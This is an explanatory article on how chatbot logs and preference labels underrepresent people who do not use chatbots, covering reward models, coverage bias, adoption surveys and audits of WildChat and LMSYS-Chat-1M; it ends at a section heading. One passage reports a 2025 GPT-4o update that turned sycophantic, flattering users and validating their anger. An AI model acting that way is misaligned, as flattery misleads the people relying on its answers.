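# Unrepresentative User Data in Language Models: How Chat Logs and Preference Labels Leave Needs Unmeasured, and How to Sample Better

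## How chat logs and human preferences shape a language model

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. In a second phase, called post-training, they train it to answer questions and follow instructions. For this phase, and for testing the result, they need to know what people want from a model and which answers people like. Much of that knowledge comes from chat logs, which are records of real conversations between users and a model, and from preference labels, which are people's judgements that one answer is better than another, or thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

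Chat logs cover only people who have used a chatbot, and preference labels come only from those who rate answers. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025 in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The paper's own survey found that regular chatbot users were more urban, more educated and more often male than the rest. If developers learn what to build from people who already use the product, they may fail to measure everyone else's needs.

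There are still good reasons to use such data. The classic demonstration is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained on customers' prompts and contractors' judgements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Until then, researchers had often fine-tuned models on academic collections of language tasks. But when contractors sorted the customers' prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, while only 3.5% asked for classification and 2.6% asked questions about a supplied passage, both common tasks in the academic collections. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a common baseline. The team also fine-tuned the same base model on two academic collections, T0 and FLAN, and those versions won 26.8% and 29.8%. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured InstructGPT, but the results still show that researchers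 had guessed poorly at what people wanted and could use the logs to correct that guess.

### What happens to one conversation

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a polite letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The answer fills a page. She writes back that three sentences would be enough, gets a shorter letter and clicks thumbs-up.

Whether the developer may learn from what she typed depends on her account type and settings. According to OpenAI's policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and excludes business accounts by default. According to its help-centre page of the same title, if a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

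Other companies have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, as sources of interactions that OpenAI may use to train the model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, includes chats and coding sessions from users who allow it or who send feedback. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes chats with its Gemini apps. None of the three discloses how much of the training data comes from users, so an outsider cannot tell how much the tenant's letter influences a model.

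The most direct use of chat logs is fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from customers and other contractors. The customers therefore did not decide what a good reply to their prompts looked like.

The tenant's complaint about length is usable too. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) sets out a method in which the model scores its original answer twice, once as written and once with the complaint in view. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the training signal is

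$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ the prompt, $y_i$ the token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it and $o$ the user's follow-up message. Say a token in the letter's rambling second paragraph had probability 0.6 at first and 0.1 once the complaint is in view. The signal is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79, and training makes that token less likely. Nobody has to click anything, so the method can draw on people who never rate answers, though not on people who close the window without a word. How much such messages help is uncertain. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted them from two public sets of logs and found that training on their content improved performance on short questions written by researchers but not on longer and more complex ones.

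The same conversation can also become a test prompt. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the old model's last reply and having a candidate model write a new one. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, to estimate how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as 15 or 6.67. OpenAI calls the prompts representative of recent usage, which makes them suitable for forecasting behaviour in ChatGPT traffic, but they don't measure how well the model would serve people who don't use ChatGPT. Researchers outside the companies have also turned WildChat, a public set of volunteered conversations, into several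 benchmarks that rank models, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog.

Finally, logs influence what a company thinks its product is for. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier, and that this use would become a bigger part of its safety work. A use can change a company's priorities in this way only if it appears in the logs.

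### What happens to one preference label

Suppose a rater compares the long letter with the short one and picks the short one. A single choice is of little use for training, because the model will write millions of letters that no rater sees. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that learns from many such choices to score answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

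To get from choices to scores, reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into one score per option. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the short letter has a score of 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%, that the rater picks the short letter. Scores of 10.2 and 9.4 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.37 if she picked the short letter and 1.17 if she picked the long one, so unexpected labels change the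 scores more. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out. People who prefer A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and a single number must represent everything they care about.

The same arithmetic produces leaderboards. In an arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, the votes yield a score for each model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as the foundation of the Elo ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a 69% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 139 points. The visitors are volunteers, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that such crowdsourcing may favour researchers, AI enthusiasts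 and people from industrialised countries.

A reward model can be trained on the preferences of a small group of people. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, whose rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts from customers. The team capped each customer at 200 prompts so that heavy users would not dominate, and tested the model on prompts from customers who were not in the training data. Contractors who had produced no training data liked the model about as much as those who had. This is evidence that the result holds for new customers and new contractors, but it is weaker evidence about other people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

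Preference labels matter less to post-training than they did in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), Lambert treats training on preferences as one component of post-training and says it mostly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer method rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. It doesn't need raters' opinions, though someone still has to choose the problems. An unusual group of raters would therefore probably affect the tone, length and manner of a model's answers more than its arithmetic.

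User ratings can still have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The small group of users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Because this failure involved ChatGPT's own users, it isn't evidence about groups missing from the data.

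### Who the numbers speak for

Terms from survey research help describe how user data can be unrepresentative. The target population is the people or uses that an evaluation or training signal is meant to represent. The sampling frame is the list or stream from which a sample is drawn, such as one product's chat logs. Selection bias is a systematic difference between those who enter a sample and those who do not. Coverage error is error that arises because part of the target population cannot enter the sample.

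If a study of chat logs is meant to represent all adults, the absence of people who have never used a chatbot causes coverage error. People who use a chatbot but never rate its answers are within the sampling frame for ratings, but if they differ from those who do rate, the ratings have selection bias. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses this bias by modelling which interactions receive feedback. Similar problems arise before post-training. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares the overrepresentation of English-speaking, educated and affluent people in web text to the old problem of sampling frames in surveys.

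One can calculate the size of the coverage error. Let a share $c$ of the target population be covered, and let $m_C$ be the average of some quantity among the covered and $m_U$ the average among the uncovered. The true average is

$$m = c\,m_C + (1 - c)\,m_U.$$

A perfect analysis of the log gives $m_C$. Subtract the true average from it:

$$\text{bias} = m_C - m = (1 - c)(m_C - m_U).$$

Suppose that 49% of a country's adults use a chatbot, that 80% of them are satisfied with its answers, and that 50% of the other adults would be satisfied if they asked it their own questions (both satisfaction rates are invented). The satisfaction rate for all adults would then be 0.49 × 80% + 0.51 × 50% = 64.7%. An estimate from the chat logs, which cover only users, would be 80%, or 15.3 points too high.

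Both factors must be nonzero for there to be a bias, so low coverage does harm only to the extent that the people left out differ from users on what is being measured. If 78% of non-users would be satisfied, the log would be off by about one point, even though it misses half the country. But the log contains no information about $m_U$. With 49% coverage and 80% satisfaction among users, the national figure could be anywhere from 39.2%, if no non-users would be satisfied, to 90.2%, if all of them would.

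More data from the same frame does not narrow that range. With 1,000 randomly chosen users from the log, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 1.3 points, and with a million it is 0.04 points. The bias stays at 15.3 points because every new record comes from the same 49%, so the total error (the square root of squared bias plus squared standard error) falls only from 15.35 points to 15.30. A random sample of just 100 people from the whole country, all of whom tried the chatbot, would have a standard error of about 4.8 points and no coverage bias. The larger log is arguably worse in practice, since its tiny margin of error can make people confident in the wrong number. Survey methodologists met this problem with web surveys, where large samples could still have selection error, as *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recounts. If new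 kinds of people sign up, however, $c$ rises and the frame itself changes.

Zhou and colleagues compare the neglect of people who do not use chatbots to psychology's long reliance on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Those narrow pools of participants skewed psychology's findings and limited how far they generalised. The parallel is a reason to check for a similar skew in chatbot data, but it cannot show how large $m_C - m_U$ is for any particular use of a chatbot.

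### Absent groups, absent tasks and averages

The coverage formula deals with people who are missing altogether. Needs can also go unmeasured when everybody is present.

Reweighting a chat log cannot correct for a group's absence, because there are no records to weight up. Someone has to recruit members of that group.

A task can be missing from chat logs even when the people who do it use a chatbot. The tenant may use one for letters every week but never ask it to organise the rota for her mother's care, because it once failed at something similar, she does all that by telephone, or the idea has not occurred to her. Collecting more of her conversations would yield more letters. To learn about the rota, a researcher would have to ask her how she spends her time. Synthetic data has the same limit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes it as a supplement where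 data is "sparse or imbalanced", but developers can only request examples of a task after somebody has noticed that it is missing.

Even when a group and its task are both in the data, an average can hide them. Suppose 90% of test prompts come from one group, which gets a good answer 85% of the time, and 10% come from another, which gets one 45% of the time. The overall score is 81%. A new model raises the larger group to 88% and drops the smaller one to 30%. The overall score rises to 82.2%, so the developer releases the new model. Separate scores for the two groups would have shown the drop without any more data. Reward models can hide a minority in the same way, since pooled labels, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, do not recover a neutral "human preference".

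### A possible feedback loop

These gaps might also feed themselves. Zhou and colleagues speculate that building for current users leaves the needs of non-adopters (in their study, people who use chatbots at most once every couple of months) unsupported, so that their participation declines further. Spelled out, the hypothesis runs like this:

1. A group gets poor answers, and more of its members stop using the product or never start.
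2. Its share of the logs and labels falls.
3. Developers tune and test the model on what remains, and the group's answers fall further behind.

When dissatisfied users leave, average satisfaction in the chat log can rise even though the model has not improved for anyone. Suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each, with 90% satisfied in the first and 60% in the second. If the dissatisfied users leave each month and each group's satisfaction rate stays the same, 729 users remain in the first group after three months and 216 in the second. The second group's share of the log falls from 50% to 23%, and average satisfaction in the log rises from 75% to 83%.

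The other two steps are empirical claims, and both are open to doubt. Several of the non-adopters whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed said they had nobody to teach them, a problem that better answers would not fix. A model can also serve people well when little of its training data comes from them. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though these were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues reply that such incidental abilities lack the systematic testing that would make them dependable.

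A developer could test the first and third steps separately. To test the first, it could improve the answers to one group's typical requests for a random half of new users, then count how many in each half come back. Simply comparing people who got good answers with people who got bad ones would be weaker evidence, because they may differ in other ways. To test the third, it could keep a fixed set of the group's prompts and have members of the group score each new model's answers. If the loop is real, those scores should fall further behind everyone else's as the group's share of the log shrinks.

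## Choosing a target population and counting who is missing

Whether a chat log is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent, so anyone who builds or judges an evaluation has to name that population first. The obvious candidates are a product's current users, the people likely to start using it soon, everyone its answers affect, and all adults.

### What speaks for each choice

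The simplest target population is current users. A developer who wants to know whether its customers will like a new release needs to study nobody else. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to an interview and heard from people in 159 countries. The company wanted the views of those "who already use AI". That is a sensible aim, though a reader who saw only the title might take the 81,000 for the general public.

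*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and 51% never did. 24% used one at least daily. Because some people use chatbots much more than others, researchers must also choose whether to count people or conversations. Suppose that daily users have two conversations a day and other users have one a week (both rates are invented). Daily users would then be about half of all users but produce 93% of the conversations. A random sample of conversations is suitable for estimating how often an answer goes wrong, but it gives heavy users far too much weight when estimating how many people get good answers.

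A developer planning for growth will also care about likely users. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), an article on the same survey, reports that 21% of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. Adding them brings the population to about 60% of adults. Stated intentions are a rough guide, but 21% is plausible, since the share of adults who had used ChatGPT grew by 10 percentage points over the previous year, which is 15% of those who had not used it before.

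The argument for counting everyone affected is moral, because people can bear the consequences of a model's answers without ever having opened a chatbot. Examples include the landlord who receives the tenant's letter and the customer who takes a billing problem to an automated service. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index, notes that automated customer service is common among the businesses that build Claude into their own systems. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Even if every chatbot user reads them, at least 11% of adults read them and do not use a chatbot. The drawback of this population is that nobody has a list of its members.

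All adults are the right population when the claim is about the public. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes access to AI as something that "should be treated as a basic right". A company that holds this view can hardly limit its evaluations to people who have already signed up, and neither can a government that wants to replace a paper form with a chatbot. This population still leaves out children, and evaluators have to decide which country's adults to count.

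How biased a figure is depends on the target population. In the earlier example, with invented satisfaction rates of 80% among users and 50% among everyone else, the figure from the chat log is exactly right for current users, about 5 points too high for current and likely users together, and about 15 points too high for all adults. The 5 points assume that likely users would be no easier to satisfy than other non-users, which is probably too pessimistic. If the target is everyone affected, users' satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure, because the tenant may be delighted with a letter that tells her landlord something false.

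Developers should choose the target population based on the claim they want to publish. To claim that "people prefer the new model," they need a sample of people in general. A developer who cannot afford that can sample ChatGPT users and claim only that "ChatGPT users prefer the new model."

### Half of American adults never use a chatbot

The 51% is an average over very different groups. The share who never use a chatbot rises with age, from 34% of adults under 30 to 39% of those aged 30 to 49, 58% of those aged 50 to 64, and 77% of those 65 and over. Among lower-income adults, 41% use chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. The share who do not use them is between 50% and 54% among White, Black and Hispanic adults, but only 29% among Asian adults. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at nearly the same rate.

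The survey also has coverage problems. Its target population excludes people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and Pew interviewed only in English and Spanish. All but 189 respondents answered online. The response rate is 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. If people who avoid online surveys also avoid chatbots, the true share of non-users is higher than 51%. Pew weights respondents by how often they use the internet, among other things, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all.

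The difference between the 51% and the 66% of a year earlier does not show that non-use fell by 15 points, because Pew Research Center asked different questions in the two years. For *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025), Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and counted the 20% who had heard nothing about it as never having used it. In 2026, Pew asked everyone "Do you ever use" a chatbot, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples.

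These changes affect the measured share of non-users in opposite ways. Asking about any chatbot lowers it, because people who use only Gemini, for example, now count as users. Asking about present use raises it, because someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up counts as a user only under the old wording.

Comparing ChatGPT use alone is fairer. When Pew asked in 2026 which chatbots people use, 44% named ChatGPT, up from the 34% who had ever used it in 2025. So about 10 of the 15 points reflect growth in ChatGPT use, and the other 5 are people who use some other chatbot. The wording still differs between the years, but the new wording should if anything have lowered the 2026 figure, and with more than 5,000 respondents in each survey, a 10-point rise is too large to be chance. Non-use is falling, though the exact speed is less certain.

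### Who turns up in the companies' data

Counting users and non-users misses differences in how much people use a product. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), an October article on the February survey, shows that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, whereas men were 11 points ahead in 2024. But 27% of men use one daily, compared with 20% of women. If there are as many women as men, men make up about 57% of daily users, and a sample of conversations will lean towards men despite the similar numbers of male and female users.

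The companies' own data cover many more countries than Pew's, but they include only users. OpenAI publishes ChatGPT statistics as OpenAI Signals. The documentation for the first version describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month, which software sorts by topic without anyone reading them. OpenAI relies on the ages users declare, and drops users who declare none or are under 18. It infers gender from first names, using a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes business accounts and Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

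ChatGPT's user base has broadened. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and found that its early users were disproportionately male. Quartz reported from the same paper that about 80% of users had typically masculine names when ChatGPT launched, but that more than half had typically feminine names by June 2025. Nearly half of the messages from users who gave an age came from people aged 18 to 25.

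Older users' share of ChatGPT messages has since grown. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share in the first quarter. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) shows that by the second quarter, the share from people 35 and over had risen over the year in almost every country, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Because these are shares of messages, a rise can mean that more older people have joined or that the same people write more.

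Who uses a chatbot depends heavily on the product. In the Pew survey, equal shares of men and women used ChatGPT, but a larger share of men than women used Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Claude. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their usage of Claude. Of these users, 12% were women and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Respondents chose whether to answer, and Anthropic left out infrequent users, so the share of women among all Claude users may well be higher than 12%. Still, conversations sampled from Claude would probably come from a quite different group of people than conversations sampled from ChatGPT.

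Differences between countries are larger still. Anthropic (2025) divides each country's share of Claude usage by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. The score is 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person is about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Across countries, a 1% higher income per person goes with 0.7% more use, so a country ten times as rich as another typically uses Claude about five times as much.

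Anthropic observes that in countries where few people have adopted Claude, early adopters with technical tasks still dominate the user base. A developer who adds thousands of conversations from a poorer country with low adoption could therefore collect mostly programmers' conversations and few from its other residents.

### Will wider adoption cure the skew?

If the people missing from the data are becoming users anyway, a developer can wait for them instead of paying to recruit them. The strongest evidence for this view is that the gender gap among American chatbot users closed in under two years without any help from evaluation designers.

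Age is a harder case. The figures below show the percentages of US adults who use ChatGPT, from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). The wording changed between 2025 and 2026. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Age group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| 30–49 | 21 | 27 | 41 | 55 |
| 50–64 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 37 |
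| 65 and over | 4 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| Youngest minus oldest, in points | 29 | 37 | 48 | 42 |
| Youngest divided by oldest | 8.3 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

The youngest adults were eight times as likely as the oldest to use ChatGPT in 2023 and are about three times as likely now. But the gap in percentage points is wider than it was in 2023 and has only just begun to shrink. If the oldest group kept gaining 9 points a year, it would reach the youngest group's present level in late 2030.

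The same distinction helps interpret the geographical evidence, on which OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and the company later wrote that the adoption gap is closing. But if one country goes from 1 user per thousand people to 10 while another goes from 50 to 200, the gap between them widens from 49 users per thousand to 190, even though the first country has grown tenfold and the second only fourfold. OpenAI's country comparisons are also rankings, so Haiti's rise from 91st to 82nd place in early 2026 does not show how many more messages Haitians send.

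Anthropic's March figures show Claude use becoming more even across US states but less even across countries. The five states with the most use per person accounted for 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. This convergence has slowed. At the current pace, use per person would become roughly equal across states in five to nine years, compared with Anthropic's earlier estimate of two to five. The 20 leading countries increased their share of per-person use from 45% to 48%. These figures cover only Claude, and ChatGPT may be spreading differently.

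Even equal adoption would not immediately make the log representative. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If newcomers are 20% of users and everyone else sends 50% more messages than they do, newcomers account for only 14% of messages.

This matters more if late arrivals want different things, and Anthropic's data suggest that they do. Among people who had signed up a year earlier, 38% of conversations were personal, compared with 44% for the newest users. The longest-standing users were overrepresented in AI research and startup fundraising, and the newest in writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total on Claude's website and app, so a benchmark with the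 November proportions would have been out of date by February. Anthropic attributes part of the change in mix to school holidays, which reduced coursework, and part to a wave of more casual sign-ups.

Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, which gives some support to waiting for more people to become users. The newcomers mainly changed the proportions of tasks, and a developer can adjust those by weighting. But Anthropic sorts work tasks with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up occupations, which is poorly suited to revealing that people want help with unpaid care for a relative. The newcomers also may not resemble the people who still stay away.

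Long-standing users' conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, with Claude itself judging success. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 with further controls for model, country and type of use. People may learn to use chatbots well, but the difference could also be survivorship bias. Anthropic acknowledges this, since it did not observe people who had signed up a year earlier and left. Comparing people within a task does not remove the problem, because those for whom Claude did that task badly may be the ones who quit. A developer therefore cannot tell from these data whether today's newcomers will become successful regulars.

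Wider adoption seems to be correcting some imbalances among users but not others. A developer who only needs American men and women to both be represented can probably wait for adoption to spread. Waiting for older people, poorer people or poorer countries to be represented would take years, and the developer would be building products in the meantime.

### Have non-users chosen to stay out?

Another objection is that non-users have considered chatbots and decided against them, so they shouldn't be counted as missing. On this view, an evaluation of chatbots can leave them out, just as an evaluation of bicycles usually leaves out people who don't want to cycle. In the Pew survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using a chatbot, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who said it was not at all likely.

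The objection succeeds for a developer whose target population is current users, but it explains less for the other populations. Among all adults, 13% had heard nothing about chatbots, and among those 65 and over, 30% had heard nothing. If none of these people use a chatbot, they make up about a quarter of all non-users, and they can hardly have chosen not to use something they had never heard of. Lack of interest also overlaps with other reasons. Pew asked non-users about five reasons, and the percentages who called each one major add up to 191, so the average non-user gave nearly two. Someone who believes that chatbots make things up has a good reason to be uninterested, and might become interested if chatbots stopped making things up.

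What a developer should do depends on which reason is at work:

- **Lack of interest (60% major, 23% minor).** A developer should take a considered refusal at face value and not count it as a failure of the product. It can still ask these people which tasks take up their time, provided it doesn't treat the answers as demand for a chatbot.
- **Worry about personal information (54% major, 24% minor).** Better answers will not help here. Stronger privacy protections might, along with ways of testing a model that do not require people to hand over their conversations. The same worry probably leads some users to opt out of training, which would make privacy-minded people scarce in the training data even when they do use the product.
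- **Distrust of the answers (45% major, 30% minor).** This is the reason that an evaluation can do most about. A developer can have non-users bring their own questions and check the answers. If the answers are poor, the distrust is justified and the model needs work. If they are good, the developer has evidence to show people.
- **Not knowing how (29% major, 26% minor).** These non-users have not clearly chosen anything. Those who called it a major reason amount to about 15% of all US adults. They need instruction or a simpler product, and an evaluation meant to include them needs the clumsy first messages that beginners write as well as the polished prompts of regulars.

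Only 3% gave fear of other people's judgement as a major reason. Pew's list of possible answers did not include cost, disability or the lack of a suitable device, so it is only a starting point for a developer's own questions.

The objection that non-users chose to stay away is weakest when the target population is everyone affected by language models. A person can refuse to open a chatbot but cannot stop a landlord, a bank or a search engine from using a language model. Someone who avoids chatbots because their answers are unreliable has, if anything, a stronger interest than most in whether the bank's model answers messages correctly.

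## Checking what a chat log represents

Once a developer has chosen a target population, it has to find out how far its chat log is from that population. An audit can do this in four steps:

1. List the filters between a person in the target population and a conversation in the file, and count what each filter removes.
2. Sort the conversations by task.
3. Sort a reference sample (conversations from people closer to the target population) in the same way, and compare the two.
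4. Report every result both per conversation and per person.

Researchers outside the AI companies often use two public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both are good examples because the people who built them explained how they did it.

### From a person to a stored conversation

The filters to look for are the product, consent, retention, volume and cleaning.

A chat log includes only people who used a particular product. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Users did not need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. They think that most users had links to the IT community and that Reddit posts brought in more people from certain forums. They also suspect that anonymity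 attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with registration. About 30% of the addresses were in Russia, China and Hong Kong, probably because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from their own free website between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model, compare two unnamed models, or compare two models of their choice. The site offered 25 models, but 49% of the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, the group's own open model and the site's default. Zheng and colleagues write that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

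WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were both collected from free, anonymous services that were open in some of the same months, yet the logs differ. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both, finds a cluster of requests for Midjourney (an image generator) in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. At most one of the logs can match the mix of requests from chatbot users in general, and possibly neither does.

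Asking for consent excludes people who decline and also changes what the others write. WildChat's users had to accept an agreement saying their data might be published, then a pop-up repeating this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who know this may behave differently. A log like this probably underrepresents conversations about debts, illnesses and employers.

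Retention covers what a company keeps and what its researchers may use. Even OpenAI's staff see only part of ChatGPT's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested new models without conversations from users who had opted out of model improvement. They also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, the coding product Codex, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone who mainly uploads photos of letters from the tax office and asks ChatGPT to explain them would be almost absent from their data.

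### A few people can supply most of a log

Suppose that 90 people have one conversation each and 10 people have 50 each. The log then holds 590 conversations, and 500 of them, or about 85%, come from a tenth of the users.

Suppose programming makes up 60% of the heavy users' conversations and 10% of everyone else's (both invented). Per conversation, programming's share is 309/590, or 52%. If the auditor instead calculates programming's share for each person and averages those shares, the result is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. Both numbers are correct, but a developer who knows only the first will think that users mostly want programming. Capping the number of conversations per person is a compromise between the two measures. If the developer keeps at most five per person, the heavy users' share of the log falls to 50 out of 140, or 36%.

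The skew in real logs can be just as strong. When Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) prepared WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, they dropped 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or looked like shared networks. These addresses were 0.2% of the total but accounted for 21% of the conversations. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of the users in the full release had only one conversation.

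An IP address is an unreliable way to identify a person. Someone who moves from home to a café can be counted as two users, and a whole office can be counted as one. Some of the one-time "users" may be bots, since Hicke and Tomlinson traced sudden jumps in the number of addresses to automated traffic.

Heavy users can also make one kind of task look more popular than it is. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of the English conversations in the first WildChat release involved fiction, and that heavy users dominated this use. One user requested the same time-travel story, with small changes, in more than 30 conversations. A test set of randomly drawn conversations could include several versions of that story and no prompts for a rarer task.

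Repeat users also make results look more precise than they are, because one person's conversations resemble each other. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react when a model refuses a request, corrected for this, and the standard error of one WildChat estimate grew 6.55-fold. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so for that estimate the log was only as informative as a sample of independent conversations 1/43 its size. *RAW* notes that the published LMSYS-Chat-1M file has no user identifiers, so auditors can't make the same correction there and can report results only per conversation, not per person.

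The unit of sampling also affects what a sample represents. Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random, so a conversation with 20 messages is 20 times as likely to enter their sample as a conversation with one message.

### What cleaning removes

Researchers usually delete part of a log before analysing it, so two papers that both use WildChat may have studied quite different collections. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with all 1,039,785 conversations in the first release and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped immediate refusals and everything labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 conversations from the remainder.

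*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the version of WildChat-4.8M most people download lacks 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the original, because a filter judged them toxic. After removing duplicates, overlaps with the first release and conversations in other languages, the researchers had 1,016,665 English conversations. A further filter for repeated seven-word sequences left 247,830, so about three quarters of the English conversations repeated text from others.

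Much of the copying comes from software. Hicke and Tomlinson define a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations, and templates account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common one, which begins about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. An auditor who counts these as 200,000 requests from the public will misjudge what people want.

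Deleting every template would also be a mistake. The second most common, with about 146,000 conversations, asks for Midjourney prompts, and its conversations did not arrive in a sudden burst like those of the other leading templates. Many may come from people who found a useful prompt online and pasted it in. The toxicity filter involves a similar choice. Most of the messages it catches are sexual, and a developer may have good reasons not to train on them, but the people who wrote them often asked for other things in the same conversation.

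An auditor should therefore publish the number of conversations left after each deletion, for each language and country that the log records. If cleaning removes 20% of the English conversations and 60% of the Vietnamese ones, the remaining log represents a different mix of users.

### Finding something to compare the log with

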